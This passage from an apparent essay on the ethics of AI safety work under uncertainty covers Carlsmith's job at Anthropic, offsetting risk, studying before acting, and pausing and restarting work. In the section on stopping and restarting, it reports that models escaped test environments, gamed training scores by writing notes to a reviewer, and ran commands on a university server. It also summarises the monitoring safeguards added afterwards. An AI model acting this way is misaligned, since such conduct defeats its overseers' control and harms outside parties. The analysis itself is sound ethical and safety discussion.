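His decision does not depend on that judgment, because he thinks a person can do good work inside a harmful company. In a footnote he accepts that someone who joins such a company will, by default, strengthen whatever it is doing, but he thinks the good done in a particular job can outweigh this effect. He then asks whether taking such a job would also be permissible for someone who believes there are moral limits on how one may pursue good ends. He doesn't try to settle the question, but he has a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to work where they do. If they are, he argues, a company's being harmful is not enough to show that nobody should work there.

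He also considers whether Anthropic ought to stop because it belongs to a group that would do better if everyone stopped. He replies that some other developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Unlike in the game with the higher risk, their behaviour does not depend on what they expect of Anthropic, so its restraint would not influence them. He does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

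Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a halt, commented that Carlsmith's post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. He thought Carlsmith had overlooked the obvious alternative of opposing the company from outside, such as by working for an international treaty. Richard Chappell, the philosopher who wrote about the Paralysis Argument, replied that Colbourn and Carlsmith weighed the same considerations differently. That reply is fair but incomplete, because Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside. He says that companies can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

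A stronger case against him starts from his own beliefs. If no private company should impose this risk, then Anthropic is taking part in something wrong, and he is contributing to it freely and knowingly. He can't argue that someone else would do the job just as well, since he is joining because of skills that few others have. Those skills may also help the company commercially, as RLHF helped OpenAI, because a chatbot with a well-designed character is easier to sell. His reputation as an independent critic may reassure outsiders, a danger he mentions himself. His evidence that joining is permissible is an intuition about people he knows and likes, and one would expect his judgment of them to be biased.

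The unilateralist's curse further weakens that evidence. The safety researchers at Anthropic are mostly people who judged the company favourably enough to join, while those who judged it harshly work elsewhere, so it isn't surprising that Carlsmith knows thoughtful people there who think they are doing good. In February 2026, about three months after he was due to start, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind. Carlsmith had already warned against relying on such promises, and against expecting Anthropic to make great sacrifices to do the right thing. So his argument isn't naive, but much of the good he hopes a leading company will do requires sacrifices.

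There is a strong case that his work is morally impermissible, but a weaker case that it doesn't help. One person writing about Claude's character adds very little to the speed of the race, while the document will influence how a system used by millions of people behaves. He does not share the aim of winning, and he publicly supports restrictions on his own employer. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that makes him less complicit than someone who joins to build the most powerful model, though still complicit if Anthropic is doing wrong. He avoids complicity only if it is permissible for Anthropic to race when others would race anyway, which he calls a complicated question.

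### Shares in the company

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. A reader asked why Carlsmith would accept them, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe, and saying so could cost him a lot of money. An Anthropic employee answered that he almost never thought about his own shares when he argued inside the company for decisions that would cost it money, and that he had legally pledged half of them to charity. Another reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what influences them.

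Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. He decided to accept them for now and keep the question open, because he did not want to turn down such large sums casually. He mentioned what he could donate, but also his own security, his freedom to change careers and the possibility of having children. His candour does not remove the incentive, and the shares could influence him most on the decisions that he thinks could matter to everyone alive.

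Apollo Research has a stricter policy and excludes any employee with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company. Carlsmith's job is different because he helps design the product from inside the company, and almost all his colleagues hold shares too. One participant thought his shares could even help him, because colleagues might listen more readily to someone who would lose money along with them, though this gives outsiders no reason to trust him. Anthropic could remove the conflict by paying its safety staff the same amount in cash. Carlsmith raised that possibility himself, and worried that if safety staff instead took less money than their colleagues, fewer good researchers would choose safety work.

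## What the duty still requires

Carlsmith took his job without being sure that Anthropic does more good than harm, and many people in AI safety have similar doubts about their own work. Doubt about one way of helping changes what they ought to do, but they still have a reason to do something. Suppose a passer-by sees a child clinging to a rock and can't tell whether swimming out would save her or knock her off. He may not simply walk home, since his doubt doesn't make her any safer. He should look for a rope or ask somebody who knows the water.

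### Finding out first

Launching the hypothetical effort now, with its 60% chance of helping, would lower the average risk by 0.4 percentage points. Launching it only if a fully reliable study found that it would help would lower the average risk by 1.2 points. The study is therefore worth doing if the delay adds less than 0.8 points of risk, which is 64 million expected deaths.

How long a delay is justified depends on how fast the opportunity fades. If each year of waiting halved the effort's effect, good or bad, a one-year study would still be better than launching at once (0.6 points versus 0.4), but a two-year study would be worse (0.3 points).

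Real studies make mistakes. The table assumes that a study is equally likely to be wrong whether the effort would help or harm. The last column gives the maximum weight that harm done can have, relative to harm prevented, for an effort that passes the study to still be justified.

| How often the study is right | Average fall in risk (points) | Chance that an effort it clears will help | Largest weight on harm done |
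|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 78% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 86% | 6 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 93% | 13.5 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 100% | no limit |

A study that is right 60% of the time does no better on average than launching at once, because even after an unfavourable result the effort still has a 50% chance of helping, which is no reason to drop it. But someone who gives extra weight to harm she causes gains even from this poor study, because a favourable result raises the most weight she can give that harm and still justify the effort from 1.5 to 2.25. The people most afraid of backfire therefore have the strongest reason to fund research into it.

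Often no reliable test exists. Nobody can run a trial of what a grant does to a race between companies, and even testing a company's own model on its own computers is hard. Anthropic wrote after the incidents of 2026 that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules, but it admits that finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

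More inquiry is useful only if it might change the decision. Karnofsky expected estimates of whether safety work helps in the long run to drift towards 50% as people thought of more considerations. If he is right, a helper who waits for a clear answer about the distant future will wait forever. She can still learn about nearer effects, such as whether companies have used similar research to build more capable models. Beyond that, she has to choose on the evidence she has, and it matters how much damage her choice would do if it turned out badly.

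### A drug known not to be the best

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She clearly ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better.

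Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) contrasts objectivists, who hold that the right act is whichever would actually have the best results, with prospectivists, who judge an act by what a reasonable person could expect of it. Fred Feldman, an objectivist, insists that the right drug is the one that would in fact cure John. Mason sides with the prospectivists but thinks objectivist language is useful. If John's doctor, Jill, later learns that blood type determines which drug cures, she can say that drug B would have been right, and do better next time. In the same way, someone can now call OpenAI's early work on RLHF a mistake, if it was one, without blaming its researchers for failing to foresee ChatGPT.

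For AI safety, the equivalent of drug A is a modest project that is very unlikely to do harm. If such a project were certain to cut the risk by 0.5 points, it would be a better choice than the untested effort, which might cut the risk by two points but cuts it by only 0.4 on average. Jackson's case, however, depends on John's complaint being minor. If John were dying and drug A only eased his itching, Jill should pick B or C and give him an even chance of a cure. Likewise, someone who simply counts lives should prefer the untested effort to a project certain to cut the risk by only 0.1 points. Someone who gives double weight to harm done should still choose the project, since she would reject the untested effort altogether.

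In Holly Smith's harder version of the case, which Mason discusses, a doctor called Harry must choose between three treatments, each of which might cure his patient. He doesn't know any of the probabilities, only that at worst the patient could lose a foot with the first treatment, the left hand with the second or the right hand with the third. Losing the foot is the least bad. A colleague who knows the odds tells Harry that one of the two treatments that risk a hand is the best bet, but not which one. Harry can't act on this advice, and it still seems reasonable for him to choose the treatment that risks the foot. Someone with no defensible odds for her safety project is closer to Harry than to Jill, and she too can reasonably prefer the project whose failure would do the least harm.

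### Protective technology first

Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should speed up technologies that reduce catastrophic risks and slow down those that increase them. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments, funders and companies in *Differential technology development*, published in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their model is climate policy, which has favoured low-emission technology over fossil fuels. They argue that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as the technologies themselves, and name synthetic biology and AI as promising areas for applying the principle. The approach requires somebody to predict a technology's effects and influence when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible.

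The usual objection is that in AI nobody can separate protective technology from dangerous technology. A solar panel does not help anyone burn coal, but a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes the model worth selling. RLHF is the obvious example. The finding that scores on about half of a large set of safety benchmarks rise with general capability also supports the objection.

The objection is right about some work, but it treats a difference of degree as all or nothing. A method that speeds up both protective and dangerous technology can still be worthwhile if it speeds up the protective kind more. By that standard, RLHF did good if it gave safety researchers more useful time than the four to eight weeks that Christiano's critic thought it had taken away. Other work is more like the solar panel. Better isolation for test computers doesn't make any model more capable, and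 neither does a stockpile of protective masks against an engineered pathogen. Software that finds security flaws falls in between, since it helps attackers as well as defenders, but a careful developer could give it first to the people who have to fix the flaws.

A helper in doubt should therefore favour protective work that is easy to separate from advancing AI, but that work may not be enough. Masks, for example, don't protect anyone from an AI system that takes control of a power grid, and making such a system obey its operators may require the same research that makes it profitable.

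### Stopping and restarting

Organisers may still be able to stop an effort that nobody can test beforehand. Suppose the organisers of the invented effort would notice a backfire and end it after half the damage was done. The effort would then have a 60% chance of lowering the risk by two points and a 40% chance of raising it by one, an average fall of 0.8 points. An 80% reliable study with no delay would give the same average. But this works only if the harm shows early and stopping the effort ends it. Stopping can work for a laboratory test, but not for a published method, which the laboratory can't take back.

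Anthropic halted and restarted some of its own safety work in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, explains that after the break-ins it disclosed on 30 July, the company paused outside firms' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the way each test environment was set up. Before restarting, it made several changes:

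- A monitoring program now blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside testers must keep tests off the internet by default, and check this before each one begins.
- They should first let the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task tends to look for other ways in.
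- Instructions now tell a model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet, which had been false.

Reuters reported that the pause in outside testing had lasted several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the company had also paused some higher-risk training, most of which had resumed.

Anthropic had also stopped work earlier in the year. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was finding ways to earn high scores without doing its tasks properly, such as writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. It discarded three days of training and went back to a copy saved before the habit appeared. Most safety efforts are harder to undo than those three days of training were. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than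 10% of the tasks, and allowed those back only after they were fixed.

The August restart looks less careful. Anthropic itself set the conditions and judged that it had met them, while an independent review by METR was still at the planning stage. On 9 October, the company restricted live internet access across its internal tests until it could show that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It had widened its review beyond cybersecurity and found more misbehaviour. In one case, Mythos Preview had met an error in a university's online research tool, found a flaw in the tool and run commands on the university's server. Some of these cases may predate August, so they don't prove that the new safeguards failed, but they do suggest that Anthropic had at first checked only the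 areas where problems had already appeared.

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to its newest frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, he said that no known or suspected incident prompted the decision. Stopping before an accident and setting a review date are both improvements on August, but only Anthropic can judge whether it is satisfied. A stronger rule would specify in advance what evidence ends the pause and leave the decision to someone who does not want the work to continue. Anthropic's finding that its staff had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about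 training tasks as false alarms supports such a rule.

### Making up for added danger

A founder, donor or researcher who believes she has already raised the danger may want to make up for it by lowering it elsewhere. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that an act that imposes too much risk can sometimes become permissible when the same person also reduces risk by the same amount.

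In the main example of Barry and Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, boaters on a river release a toxin that endangers a town downstream. One boater runs a machine that removes as much toxin as her engine adds, so nobody in the town is any more likely to fall ill. Her trip may still change who falls ill, because it changes where the toxin is. Barry and Cullity compare this to shaking the bag before someone draws a lottery ball that decides who will suffer a harm. Shaking it probably changes the victim but leaves everybody's chances the same.

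Other pairings of a danger with a benefit don't justify the danger, and most of them have a parallel in AI. If Greg pollutes one river and cleans another, the benefit to the second town doesn't justify the danger to the first. Similarly, someone who has sped up dangerous AI can't make up for it by paying for malaria nets. Reducing AI risk does benefit the people who were endangered, because a global catastrophe would threaten everyone.

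The town hires another boater to remove toxin. He does, but then puts the same amount back with his own boat. He gets no credit for the removal, because he already owed it to the town. A frontier company that makes its own models safe is in much the same position. It already owes the public that work, so the work can't also make up for having sped up the race.

In the most disputed example, a boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip, then makes one himself that pollutes the river just as much. Barry and Cullity think this is wrong even though the river is no dirtier than it would have been. Karnofsky's defence of staying at the frontier similarly relies on Anthropic taking the place of less careful rivals, but he thinks Anthropic's work is less dangerous than theirs would have been.

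Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees about Ned but objects that Barry and Cullity's rule is too rigid. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin and each trip adds 100. A boater could spend $100 to remove 100 units while Ned also goes out, which leaves 1,100 in the river. Or he could pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend $50 to remove 50 units, which leaves 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first and forbids the second, though the town would prefer the second. Berkey proposes that a boater must spend at least what it would take to remove all his own pollution, because other people's bad behavior shouldn't make it cheaper to impose risks. On his proposal, the boater must then spend that money in whatever way leaves the town safest.

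Berkey adds that if no machine could remove the toxin, nobody could justify a pleasure trip by paying Ned to stay at home. No machine removes AI risk either, which is a strong objection to starting a company now with a plan to make up for the danger later. But it does not excuse someone who has already added to the danger from doing what she can to reduce it. She owes this as a form of amends, even if it can't make the original act right.

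It also matters whether someone raises the risk of a harm or causes it. In *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, Byrne imagines that a gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the gun for one with six chambers, which raises Ben's risk, then steals a bullet, which returns it to one in two. Byrne thinks that Annie does not wrong Ben if he dies. But if she fires a shot into the air and her bullet kills him, she has wronged him, even if she also stopped somebody else from doing the same. On this view, a researcher who sped up an AI race can make up for it, since other people would cause any eventual harm. But a laboratory whose own test breaks into a company's computers owes that company a remedy, however many other break-ins it prevents.

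Delay may also matter more for AI danger than for carbon emissions. Barry and Cullity cite John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions cause the loss of about six months of life in total, spread over more than a thousand years. An offset that takes effect a year late would miss about a thousandth of that loss, or four hours. The danger from AI may be concentrated in a few years. If it lasted ten, a repair that came a year late would miss a tenth of the harm, and a repair that came after a catastrophe would be useless.

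No one knows how much repair is enough. One donor tried to calculate how much a chatbot subscriber should give to AI safety to cancel the effect of her payments. The average answer was 87 cents for every dollar she paid, but the median was 6 cents, because a small chance of very great harm pulled up the average. Both figures depended on a guess that 10 to 100 times what is now spent on AI safety would cancel all the harm that AI companies do. The repair may also backfire, so it needs the same testing and monitoring as any other effort. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) concludes that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is better. The case for avoiding harm is stronger for AI, because the offset is much less certain.

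### Whether doing nothing is safe

A person who holds back adds no danger of her own and can usually still act later. Byrne would say that she wrongs nobody, since a bystander who fails to steal the gunman's bullets does not wrong Ben. But Ben is still in just as much danger. In the invented example, holding back leaves everybody with a 10% risk of death, or 800 million expected deaths.

The chance to act later is also worth little unless she uses the time to investigate. Otherwise she will know no more than before and have fewer years left to act.

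People already involved in AI have no neutral option. Anthropic describes its cybersecurity tests as "a critical step" in developing models, and while they were paused it knew less about what its unreleased models could do. A safety researcher who resigns from a frontier company may make the company somewhat less respectable, or she may leave her post to someone less careful. Doing nothing is the right default only for an outsider who has looked for a safer way to reduce the danger and a way to learn more, and has found neither.

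### Whether this asks too little

A duty with so many conditions may seem to excuse everyone. A donor could always say she was unsure whether an effort would help or do harm, read a few articles about it and keep her money. Singer's readers could have said the same about famine relief.

For people with the power to do much harm, though, the conditions are demanding. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features. A foundation that paid for a serious study of its grants, and published the result even if it was embarrassing, would give up a good deal of money and pride.

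A person also can't leave the work to whoever caused the danger. In a conversation with Barry that the Carnegie Council published, Cullity imagines two people on a beach who could each save one of two drowning swimmers. If one walks away, the other can't save just one swimmer and claim to have done his fair share. He may complain about the extra burden, but the first person's failure "doesn't let me off the hook". An academic who thinks frontier companies should pay for research into whether safety work backfires may be right, but if they don't pay, she may still have to do the research herself.

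The objection is partly correct about other people. Someone with no relevant skill, money or influence can do little to reduce AI danger, so the duty requires little of her. She may do more good elsewhere.

The preference for tested, separable and reversible work favours small projects, which may leave nearly all of a 10% risk in place. Nobody can run a trial of a treaty to slow AI development, and withdrawing from a failed one would not restore the lost trust. If the danger is as large as this illustrative figure, humanity is more like a dying patient than one with a rash, and a helper who only ever chose the mild drug would be making a mistake. The duty therefore has to leave room for large efforts that might backfire. Because these would put everyone at risk, the people who launch them need evidence beyond their own enthusiasm and should not decide alone.
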